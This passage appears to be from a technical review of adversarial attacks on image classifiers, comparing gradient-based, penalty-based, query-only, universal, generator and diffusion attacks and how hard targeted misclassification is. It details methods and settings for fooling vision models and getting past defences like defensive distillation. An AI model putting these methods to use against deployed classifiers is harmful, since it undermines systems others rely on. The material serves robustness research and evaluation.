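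Masking can also happen without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. At the first step of PGD, the gradient was exactly zero for all 500 marked bubbles they tested on a small convolutional network, and for all 500 marked and all 500 empty bubbles on a ResNet-20. The cause was rounding, as on the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein examined. The empty bubbles on the small network had nonzero gradients because the wrong class still had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, which the computer could store. Mahmood and colleagues overcame the problem with a loss based on logits.

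### How evaluators check for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model's gradients may be misleading an attack:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.
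- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign before anyone had broken the defense. Its developers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while perturbations built on another network lowered it to 67%. Sparse-RS's large lead over sPGD on the sAT and sTRADES networks is another example of this sign. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have masked gradients without showing any of the five signs.

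Recent evaluations use these comparisons as evidence both for and against masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, found that white-box attacks had strong effects while perturbations from other models had almost none, and took this as evidence against masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the gradient with random noise when attacking a defence that compresses images. The attack worked about as well, so the real gradient had evidently been of little use.

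Another check compares the gradient with measured changes in the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) did this along ten random directions per image, with steps of L2 length between 0.0001 and 0.01, and found close agreement. It also confirmed that the gradients neither vanished nor exploded. These results show that the derivatives are correct, but not that they predict the effect of an attack. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, a step of length 0.01 changes each value by only about 1/150 of a brightness level. A model could pass this test even if its loss curves too strongly for the gradient to predict the effect of a full pixel change.

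Evaluators can also add an attack that doesn't use gradients, as sparse-AutoAttack does with Sparse-RS. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that the measured robustness of many models fell significantly when Croce and Hein tested them with AutoAttack's varied attacks. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds no single procedure for detecting masking that covers deterministic models, randomised models, systems that combine several kinds of input, and agents.

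## Which attacks do not follow the two steps?

Papernot and colleagues wrote that their framework "encompasses" the attacks proposed before it, but they illustrated it with only the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Their description of the two steps leaves out the 2013 attack by Szegedy and co-authors, which has no separate selection step. Later attacks fit the two steps even less well, and some never measure sensitivity.

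### Trading size against success

To find the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a loss and added the loss to the size they were minimising:

```
minimise    c × (size of δ) + loss for the target class at x + δ
subject to  every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1
```

The constant c sets how heavily the search penalizes the size of δ. If c is too large, δ stays too small to change the label, and if c is too small, the label changes but δ is larger than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore repeated the search with different values of c. They write that they looked for the smallest c that works, but they presumably meant the largest, since c multiplies the size. This method gives the exact minimum if the loss is convex, which a neural network's loss generally isn't.

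The optimiser, L-BFGS, computes the gradient at each step, compares it with earlier gradients to estimate how the loss curves, and then changes all the pixels together. The gradient measures sensitivity, but no rule ranks the pixels or selects some of them. Each pixel's change is a trade-off between lowering the loss and staying close to the pixel's original value, which the size term encourages.

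If the size is the squared L2 norm and no pixel is at its limit, the balance at the minimum is

```
δ = −(gradient of the loss at x + δ) / 2c
```

The finished perturbation therefore follows the sensitivities at the adversarial image rather than at the original. In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin was 0.15 − 2d₁ − d₂ + 30d₁d₂. Both derivatives are negative at the original image, so DeepFool brightened both pixels and arrived at a perturbation of length 0.092. The shortest perturbation that works is about (0.065, −0.022), with length 0.068, and it darkens the second pixel. A search with a size penalty can find this perturbation from the original image, because the search can reverse the change to the second pixel when that pixel's derivative changes sign.

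### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but changed the loss, the optimiser and the way of keeping pixels valid. Their L2 attack minimises

```
(L2 norm of δ)² + c × max( highest logit other than Z_t − Z_t , −κ )
```

Here c multiplies the attack's objective instead of the perturbation's size. The objective stops falling once the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit by κ. With κ = 0, moving past the class boundary does not lower the objective further, and the size term keeps the result close to the boundary.

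To keep the pixels valid, they gave each one a new variable w that can take any value, and set

```
new pixel value = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
```

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. The attack can therefore use Adam, an optimiser common in network training that can't enforce limits by itself. The substitution also rescales the sensitivities, because a pixel with value p changes at a rate of 2p(1 − p) as w changes. This rate is 0.5 for mid-grey, 0.18 at p = 0.9 and almost zero near black or white.

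They compared the tanh substitution with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the pixels after each step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping them inside the objective makes the derivative zero for any pixel past its limit, so the search can get stuck. On MNIST with random targets, clipping after each step gave the smallest average perturbation, 3.41, compared with 3.47 for tanh and 4.11 for clipping inside the objective.

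The attack searches for the smallest c that works. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but gave larger perturbations. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%. To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per attack and took 10,000 steps for each, so each attack used 200,000 gradients, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method.

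### The comparison of seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner tested seven objectives in this search on 1,000 MNIST images. For the tanh substitution, the table gives the average L2 norm of the successful perturbations, with the success rate in brackets.

| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| gap between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
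| the same, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| gap between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| the same, smoothed | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

They summarise the difference between the best and worst objectives as a factor of three, and call cross-entropy the worst. But cross-entropy always succeeded, while the three objectives in the rows below it failed for about half of the random targets and most of the hardest ones. Their averages look small in the last two columns only because the difficult images dropped out. (The formula printed for the fifth objective takes the logarithm of a negative number, so its exact form is unclear.)

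The fourth objective shows the problem with using a fixed c. The slope of the target's probability is nearly zero at the original image, so c must be huge for the search to make progress, and it averaged about a million. Near the boundary the slope is much larger, and with such a large c the size of δ has almost no effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner attribute cross-entropy's larger perturbations to the same problem.

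For cross-entropy, they report a slope of about one millionth near the original image and 1/2 at the adversarial example. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for the loss, −log p_t. When only the source and target classes are plausible, its slope with respect to the gap between their logits is 1 − p_t, which falls from nearly 1 at the start to 1/2 at a tie. The reason cross-entropy did worse than the logit gap is therefore less clear than they suggest.

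### Selecting pixels in reverse

The number of changed pixels has no useful derivative, so Carlini and Wagner couldn't simply put the L0 norm into the same formula. Their L0 attack works in the opposite direction from JSMA, removing pixels from the perturbation instead of adding them:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that may still change.
2. Compute the objective's gradient g at the resulting adversarial image.
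3. Estimate each pixel's contribution as the size of g_i × δ_i.
4. Freeze the pixel that contributes least at its original value.
5. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

The attack includes both of Papernot's steps, but it first builds a working perturbation and then uses the sensitivities to choose which parts to remove. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, without considering its derivative, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels as when the derivative was used.

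*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also uses the product g_i × δ_i to choose which pixels to restore. On ImageNet, this score was more reliable than the score for adding pixels. This may partly explain why Carlini and Wagner's attack changes far fewer pixels than JSMA. Another reason is that the L2 attack readjusts all the remaining pixels after each removal, while JSMA never revises a change.

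Carlini and Wagner needed a different method for the L∞ norm, because penalising only the largest change leaves a slightly smaller one unpenalised, and the search swings back and forth between the two. They instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes were below it.

### Changing one pixel by trial and error

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used no derivatives. A candidate perturbation in their attack is five numbers, which give the position of one pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The attack improves a population of 400 candidates by differential evolution:

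1. Make a new candidate for each existing one by combining three randomly chosen members of the population.
2. Apply each new candidate to the image and query the network for its probabilities.
3. Keep the new candidate if it does better than the one it would replace. For a targeted attack, better means a higher probability for the target.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

The table gives untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10. The Kaggle images are a public variant of the test set that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered copies.

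| Network | Kaggle images: evolution | Kaggle images: random pixels | Original test images: evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The paper's abstract leads with the Kaggle figures. On ordinary images that the networks classified correctly, changing one pixel caused a misclassification for only a quarter to a third of them, and a targeted attack produced a given class 3.6% to 6.0% of the time. The attack changed AlexNet's label for 16% of 150 ImageNet images.

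It is unclear how much the evolutionary search helped. Su and colleagues describe the random baseline as 100 tries per image, but also write that both searches used 80,000 evaluations. The evolutionary attack averaged 12,400 to 20,000 queries on the Kaggle images. Trying all eight extreme colours at each of the 1,024 pixels would take only 8,192 queries, although it could miss the best colour, which needn't be extreme.

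This attack does not estimate sensitivity. Each query tests a complete change to a pixel, so the attack avoids the errors that make derivatives unreliable for large changes.

Su and colleagues' result doesn't make Goodfellow's explanation, in which many tiny changes add up, unnecessary, though they also suggest that it does. Their successful changes averaged more than 120 brightness levels per colour, and explaining why one change that large works doesn't explain why thousands of very small ones do.

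### Walking along the boundary

The one-pixel attack needs probabilities. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used only the label. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the network already gets wrong and brings it closer to the original. For an untargeted attack the starting image is random noise, and for a targeted attack it is any picture the network assigns to the target class. Each step has three parts:

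1. Move a short way in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. Move slightly towards the original.
3. Keep the result if the label is still one the attacker wants. Otherwise go back.

The attack also checks the label after the sideways move. Close to a flat boundary, about half of these moves should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the attack shortens later moves. This check measures how curved the boundary is but gives no information about individual pixels.

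Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with three gradient-based attacks in an untargeted test. They reported the median squared change per input value, which the table shows converted to L2 norms. The last column shows the average number of passes through ResNet-50 per image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | not reported |
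| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 7 forward, 37 backward |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 16,000 of each |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 1.2 million forward |

The Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those found by gradient-based attacks, but it needed 1.2 million queries. At 1,800 requests per minute, then the limit for Google's image service, one image would take about eleven hours.

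The table also complicates the case for joint optimisation. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner had reported perturbations of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Brendel and colleagues used the same network design but found that DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller. They used a different implementation of DeepFool and reported medians instead of means, so the ranking seems to depend on such details.

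Because the Boundary Attack never uses a gradient, hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. Defensive distillation raised its median perturbation from 1.7 to 1.8 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities. Most of these perturbations were much larger, around 8 to 25 brightness levels per value, and some images had slightly noticeable noise.

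### Gradients from labels alone

The Boundary Attack makes little use of a failed move, because it just returns to the previous image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses failed moves to estimate a gradient. From an image exactly on the boundary, a tiny move that lowers the margin gives the wrong label, and one that raises the margin gives the right label. The attack makes many random moves u and averages them, using +u if the label is wrong and −u if it is right.

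In the four-pixel classifier, classes A and B tie at 1.8 for the image (0.35, 0.5, 0.65, 0.5). A tiny move along (1, −1, −1, 1) gives A, the original label, so the attacker records the opposite direction, (−1, 1, 1, −1). A move along (1, 1, −1, −1) also gives A, so the attacker records (−1, −1, 1, 1). The average of the two records is (−1, 0, 1, 0), which is exactly the direction that favours B over A. As with score-based estimates, two random moves would rarely estimate the direction this accurately.

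Each round of HopSkipJump has three stages:

1. Search along the line between the current image and the original for the boundary, halving the interval each time.
2. Estimate the gradient's direction there from labels. The first round uses 100 random moves and later rounds use more.
3. Step away from the boundary along the estimate, halving the step until the label is wrong.

The attack uses the same selection rules as white-box attacks, stepping along the estimate itself for the L2 norm and along its signs for L∞. It therefore brings back sensitivity estimation, although it uses only labels, and this saves many queries. The table gives the median L2 norm in untargeted attacks.

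| Dataset and network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, a perturbation with a norm of 0.84 amounts to about half a brightness level per value. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, about 70% of HopSkipJump's perturbations were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same share.

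Not every later label-only attack estimates a gradient. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions by moving the same distance along each. If only one of the moves changes the label, that direction is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know the exact distance to the decision boundary along either direction.

### One perturbation for every image

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single δ that changes the labels of most images. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient is the same for every image, so a δ that lowers the margin of one class by 0.6 flips every image of that class whose margin is below 0.6. In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so it isn't obvious that one δ could work for many.

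The algorithm goes through a set of images. Whenever the current perturbation δ fails to change an image's label, DeepFool computes the smallest addition that would change it. The algorithm adds this to δ and projects the sum back into the budget. It makes several passes because an addition for one image can undo the effect on another.

With 10,000 training images and an L∞ budget of 10 brightness levels, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new ImageNet images on six networks. For GoogLeNet, 500 training images were enough to change more than 30% of labels, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no image in the training set. The new labels fell mostly into a few classes, which the researchers suspect occupy large regions of the input space.

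This attack estimates sensitivity and performs selection in advance, using other images. To attack a new image, it only has to add the resulting perturbation.

### Networks trained to produce perturbations

An attacker can also train a second network, a generator, to produce perturbations. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained one to turn an image into an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review, gives the training objective as

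```
β × (distance between input and output images) + (loss on the classifier's output)
```

added up over the training images. This is the penalty form again, with β in place of c. The attacker minimises it by adjusting the generator's weights instead of the pixels. During training, the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels passes back into the generator, so the weights gradually absorb information about which changes work. After training, a new perturbation takes one forward pass and no gradients.

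Other versions change what goes into the generator or how training limits its output. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) trained a network whose output fools the classifier when added to any image. They report better results than earlier universal attacks. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) feeds a random pattern to a generator and rescales the output to a fixed norm. AdvGAN adds a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell adversarial images from real ones, so the generator has to make its output look natural. Such a generator no longer needs access to the classifier after training, as *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) points out.

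### Generating a new image

Recent work often drops the limit on pixel changes. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) gives two reasons: people often notice pixel-level perturbations, and defences increasingly counter them. Most of these attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps.

The classifier can influence this process in several ways. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes attacks that make small changes to the intermediate noisy states instead of the finished image. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adjusts the image after each denoising step, using the classifier's gradient for the target label. It also computes a saliency map, but unlike JSMA's, this map identifies content in a reference photograph that the new image should include. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State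 Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beerens and co-authors poisoned a diffusion model's training data so that the model generated adversarial images without needing a gradient at the time of attack.

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, connect such attacks with the older penalty form. They assign every possible image a probability proportional to

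```
e^(−distance from the original) × e^(−c × attack objective)
```

The negative logarithm of this product is the distance plus c times the objective, up to a constant. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a quantity of this form, so it searches for the most probable image, whereas a generative attack draws samples. Zhang and colleagues then replace the distance from one photograph with a diffusion model trained on many pictures of the same object. Given pictures of one corgi, their attack can produce an image of the same dog in a new pose and place, which the classifier gives the label the attacker chose.

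The tests covered 26 objects with 30 target classes each. The attack succeeded in 97.82% of cases on ResNet-50, compared with 59.23% for a version built around a single photograph. Both versions drew ten samples and kept the best. In a user study, the attack's images scored 0.97 for similarity to the original object when the attack favoured conservative samples and 0.88 when it favoured those with the highest target probability. The single-photograph version scored 0.80.

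Attacks that generate an image from scratch don't add a small δ to an existing image. Subtracting a photograph of the corgi from a generated picture of it elsewhere gives a large difference with no useful meaning. Evaluators can't use a norm to confirm that the new picture still shows the same dog, so they have to ask people. *SCOOTER* (2025) does this for three diffusion attacks, with 50 annotations per experiment. These attacks fall outside the definition of an adversarial perturbation, so they aren't evidence against a framework for choosing δ.

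### How much does the framework cover?

If every attack that computes a gradient counted as following the framework, then L-BFGS, Carlini and Wagner's attacks and HopSkipJump would all count. Almost any use of gradient descent would too, since it measures derivatives and then takes a step. The framework would then distinguish attacks that use derivatives from those that don't, but it would not explain why some gradient-based attacks find much smaller perturbations than others.

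Papernot and colleagues can't have meant that an attack has to rank the inputs by sensitivity and change those at the top, because that would exclude the fast gradient sign method, one of the two attacks they used to build the framework. JSMA ranks the inputs this way, but the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount without ranking them.

A reading between these extremes is more useful. An attack follows the two steps if a fixed rule turns the sensitivities at the current image into the next change. This covers DeepFool, HopSkipJump and both of Papernot's examples. It also covers projected gradient descent if projection counts as part of the rule. Penalty-based searches fit only partly, because each step also depends on how far the image has already moved, and the attacker has to rerun the search to find c. The Boundary Attack and the one-pixel attack don't fit at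 all. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* describes sparse attacks in terms of proposal and acceptance, and that description suits both of them better.

The framework describes a large family of attacks, but "encompasses" was already too strong in 2015, because L-BFGS, which does not follow the two steps, was by then two years old. Such exceptions also matter for defence, because making sensitivities impossible to measure would stop every attack only if every attack had to begin by measuring them. The Boundary Attack's results on distilled networks show that this defence is not enough.

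| Attack | How it estimates sensitivity | How it selects the change | Follows the two steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | loss gradient, once | same amount for every pixel, by sign | yes |
| JSMA | derivatives of the class outputs, every round | highest-scoring pair of pixels | yes |
| Projected gradient descent | loss gradient, every step | best step for the norm, then projection | yes |
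| DeepFool | gradients of the logits, every round | shortest step to the nearest boundary | yes |
| HopSkipJump | labels of random nearby images | step along the estimate or its signs | yes |
| L-BFGS | loss gradient and estimated curvature | balance between loss and size | partly |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | gradient of the logit gap | balance between logit gap and size | partly |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | gradient times change, at the adversarial image | freezes the least useful pixel | in reverse |
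| Universal perturbation | gradients on other images | sum of DeepFool steps, projected | only in preparation |
| Trained generator | gradients during training | one pass through the generator | only in preparation |
| ScoreAdv | classifier's gradient, every denoising step | diffusion model builds the whole image | partly, without a small δ |
| One-pixel attack | none | evolution of complete candidates | no |
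| Boundary Attack | none | random moves that keep the wrong label | no |

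## How much harder is it to force a chosen class?

On MNIST, forcing the hardest wrong class takes a perturbation two to three times as large as forcing the easiest one. On ImageNet, it takes one about seven times as large. Both ratios compare L2 norms from Carlini and Wagner, who set no limit on perturbation size. All their attacks succeeded, so the targets differed only in the size of perturbation they required.

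When they compared objectives on MNIST, the one based on the gap between logits produced perturbations with an average L2 norm of 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. Their finished attack uses the same objective, but its averages were only 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. They don't explain the improvement. It may be because the finished attack can restart from several random points near the image, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a poor solution. The average fell by 57% for the hardest targets and by 30% for the easiest, so some of the extra difficulty in the first comparison probably came from the search for a perturbation rather than from the network.

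### Why the gap depends on the data

The table gives the average size of the finished attacks' perturbations.

| Norm | Dataset | Easiest | Random | Hardest | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
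| L∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The ImageNet ratios are less certain than the others because Carlini and Wagner label the outer columns "untargeted" and "least likely" but write that they used the easiest and hardest of 100 sampled classes.

Adding classes widens the gap between untargeted and targeted attacks, even if the new classes are no different from the old ones. Suppose the distances to the wrong classes are drawn uniformly at random between 1 and 10. With nine wrong classes, the nearest is at 1.9 on average and the farthest at 9.1. With 999, the averages are 1.01 and 9.99. More classes therefore make an untargeted attack easier and the hardest targeted attack harder, but the average distance to a random target stays at 5.5. ImageNet also has many groups of similar classes, such as dog breeds, which probably brings the nearest wrong class even closer.

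Part of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from the one-fifth of CIFAR-10 images that the network already misclassified, which needed no change for the easiest target. Without them, the easiest average would be about 0.21 and the ratio about 2.4. The rest may come from how similar the classes are. A cat looks much more like a dog than like an airplane, whereas the ten digits may differ from one another more evenly. The number of classes can't explain the difference, because both datasets have ten.

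Under L∞, rounding pixels to whole brightness levels hides some of the gap. The easiest ImageNet target needed a change of 0.004, or one brightness level, and a smaller change might have been enough if pixels could take any value.

The gap is much larger when the attacker counts changed pixels. On ImageNet, the L0 attack changed 48 pixels for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest. The hardest target therefore took 108 times as many pixels as the easiest, compared with about four times as many on the smaller datasets. An attacker uses the most effective pixels first, so each further pixel tends to add less. If the nth best pixel contributed in proportion to 1/n, doubling the effect of 48 pixels would take about 4,200 pixels in total.

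Even for the hardest ImageNet targets, the adversarial image is close to the original. An L2 norm of 2.22 is about one brightness level per colour value on Inception v3's 299 × 299 images.

### How the target changes the success rate

A strong attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds for every target, but a weak attack may succeed only for easy targets. Carlini and Wagner also tested the one-step fast gradient sign method, searching for the smallest ε that produced the target label. They counted an attempt as a failure only if no ε worked.

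| Dataset | Easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

The success rate of the same attack on the same ImageNet network could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the target. A single-step attack sets the direction of the perturbation once, and a larger ε only moves the image further in that direction, where any of the 998 other wrong classes may score higher than the target. The iterated version corrects its direction at each step and reached 98% of even the hardest ImageNet targets.

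Kurakin and co-authors' earlier ImageNet results seem to contradict this, because their iterated attack lowered accuracy to 1.8% when it aimed at the least likely class and to 26.4% when it was untargeted. But accuracy only measures how often the network still gives the right label, and an attack that misses its target can still lower accuracy by producing some third class. A targeted test therefore has two results, the remaining accuracy and the share of images that receive the target label, which can differ widely.

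With random targets, the success rate also depends on how many wrong classes the attacker can reach. Suppose an attacker can reach 100 of the 999 wrong classes from every image on one network, but only ten on another. A perfect attack on random targets succeeds about 10% of the time on the first network and 1% on the second. The second therefore looks ten times as robust, even though a perfect untargeted attack succeeds on every image for both.

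Gowal and colleagues may have found a real case of this. Xie and co-authors had trained two ImageNet networks on adversarial examples with random targets, one with extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features. That network was more robust both to attacks aimed at random classes and to ordinary untargeted PGD. When Gowal and colleagues instead aimed attacks at the most probable wrong classes one by one and counted any error, the two networks were about equally robust. They attribute this to the extra layers reducing the number of reachable classes, which would make an untargeted search more likely to miss an error without making errors impossible.

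### The cost in queries

A chosen class is also harder to reach for an attacker who can only query the model. In Su and co-authors' one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, 22.6% to 35.2% of the original test images could be pushed into some wrong class, but only 3.6% to 6.0% could be pushed into a given one. Across the nine wrong classes, that averages 0.32 to 0.54 reachable classes per image, so a vulnerable image could typically be pushed into only one or two of them.

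The query counts given earlier were a median of 11,550 for Ilyas and co-authors' targeted attack and 720 for Chen, Cheng and co-authors' untargeted one. These counts don't isolate the effect of targeting a chosen class, because the methods and the limits on the perturbation also differ.

An untargeted attacker could run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep whichever worked, but this is impractical for an attacker who can only query the model. At 11,550 queries per target, trying all 999 wrong classes for one ImageNet picture would take about 11.5 million queries. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can start with the most probable wrong classes without extra queries. Ranking the classes by their distance from the picture requires a gradient for each class, and estimating those gradients would take more queries.

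### Why evaluators aim at one class at a time

With access to gradients, it is computationally practical to target several classes in turn, and doing so finds errors that an untargeted search misses. In the four-pixel example with an L∞ budget of 0.13, the untargeted search moved toward class B, which it could not reach within the budget, and missed the reachable class C. Random restarts help only if one of them starts where the reachable class is the leading rival.

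In an example from Gowal and colleagues with two wrong classes, an untargeted attack with two random starts succeeds only 25% of the time, which implies a 13% chance per start. At that rate, an attacker would need about 32 starts to be 99% sure of finding the error, while running one search for each wrong class takes two searches.

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack applies this idea to deep networks. Each run maximises one wrong class's logit minus the true class's, and each restart targets a different wrong class. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the attack as a whole is untargeted. They compared it with ordinary PGD, giving each attack 180,000 steps per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST. They tuned ordinary PGD's settings for each network but kept MultiTargeted's fixed, which favoured ordinary PGD.

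Croce and Hein made a similar comparison when they chose the components of AutoAttack. They ran the untargeted version of their iterated attack from five starts, and the targeted version once for each of the nine most probable wrong classes. The table shows the robust accuracy each group measured on what appear to be the same three networks. Mądry and co-authors trained two of them, and the third was trained with TRADES, a later form of adversarial training. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

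| Network and L∞ budget | Equal steps: untargeted | Equal steps: class by class | AutoAttack's component: untargeted | AutoAttack's component: class by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry, 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| MNIST, Mądry, 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 89.75% | 90.57% |

With equal steps, aiming at one class at a time lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a percentage point. The gains in Croce and Hein's test are larger, partly because nine targeted runs take more computation than five untargeted ones. But more computation doesn't make up for a poor choice of direction, since AutoAttack's targeted component beat 180,000 untargeted steps on both CIFAR-10 networks with only 900 steps per image. That component also uses a better step-size rule and a different loss, so its advantage isn't due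 only to targeting.

Croce and Hein tested 36 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the targeted version was stronger on 35. The median gain was 2.5 points. The largest was 12.5, on a network whose robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted version and 35.93% under the targeted one. On an ImageNet network with a budget of 4/255, the corresponding figures were 32.0% and 27.7%. Gowal and colleagues found that aiming at only the two most probable wrong classes clearly beat an untargeted search on three of their four CIFAR-10 networks.

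MNIST is the exception in both studies. Croce and Hein's targeted version did better on only two of nine MNIST networks. Gowal and colleagues measured how much the gradients varied near each image and found that the MNIST network was far from linear. On such a network, a search aimed at the right class can also get stuck, so extra starts for a single loss may help more than extra targets.

AutoAttack's other targeted component is FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation much as DeepFool does. It uses targets mainly to save time and memory. The untargeted version needs the gradients of all the classes at every step, which is too slow and takes too much memory with 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the true class and one other class.

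### Choosing the nine classes

Both components of AutoAttack aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but these aren't always the nearest. In a linear model, the L2 distance to a rival class is the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) uses this calculation to choose the targets. MALT computes the linear distance to each of the 100 most probable wrong classes, then runs AutoAttack's iterated attack on the nearest nine. In two of the paper's ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed, while MALT succeeded by targeting classes whose logits ranked 18th and 52nd.

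Such cases are rare. The table shows robust accuracy on some of the nine networks they tested.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network | AutoAttack | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (2020) | 36.88% | 36.81% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 (Cui and co-authors) | 39.18% | 39.18% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% |

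MALT's largest gain over AutoAttack was 0.07 percentage points on CIFAR-100, or seven images out of 10,000. On ImageNet, the gains were one to three images out of 5,000. MALT also found every error AutoAttack found, although it uses only one of AutoAttack's four components. It takes at most 1,900 passes through the network per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. It ran about five times faster on ImageNet and 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. Choosing targets better therefore saves a lot of computation but barely changes the measured robustness.

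These results suggest that AutoAttack loses little by leaving 990 ImageNet classes untried, but MALT also attacks only nine classes, so the two methods could miss the same errors. When Melamed and colleagues ranked all the classes instead of the top 100, accuracy on Swin-L stayed at 59.84%, but the attack still targeted only nine of them.

The ranking could perhaps be improved. Melamed and colleagues derive it for L2 perturbations but test it with L∞ budgets, for which the linear distance uses the L1 norm of the gradient. In the four-pixel example with classes A, B and C, the nearest class to A is B under L2 and C under L∞, so the L2 formula would rank the wrong class first for an L∞ attack. Such mistakes matter less when the attack tries nine classes.

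### The dispute over adversarial logit pairing

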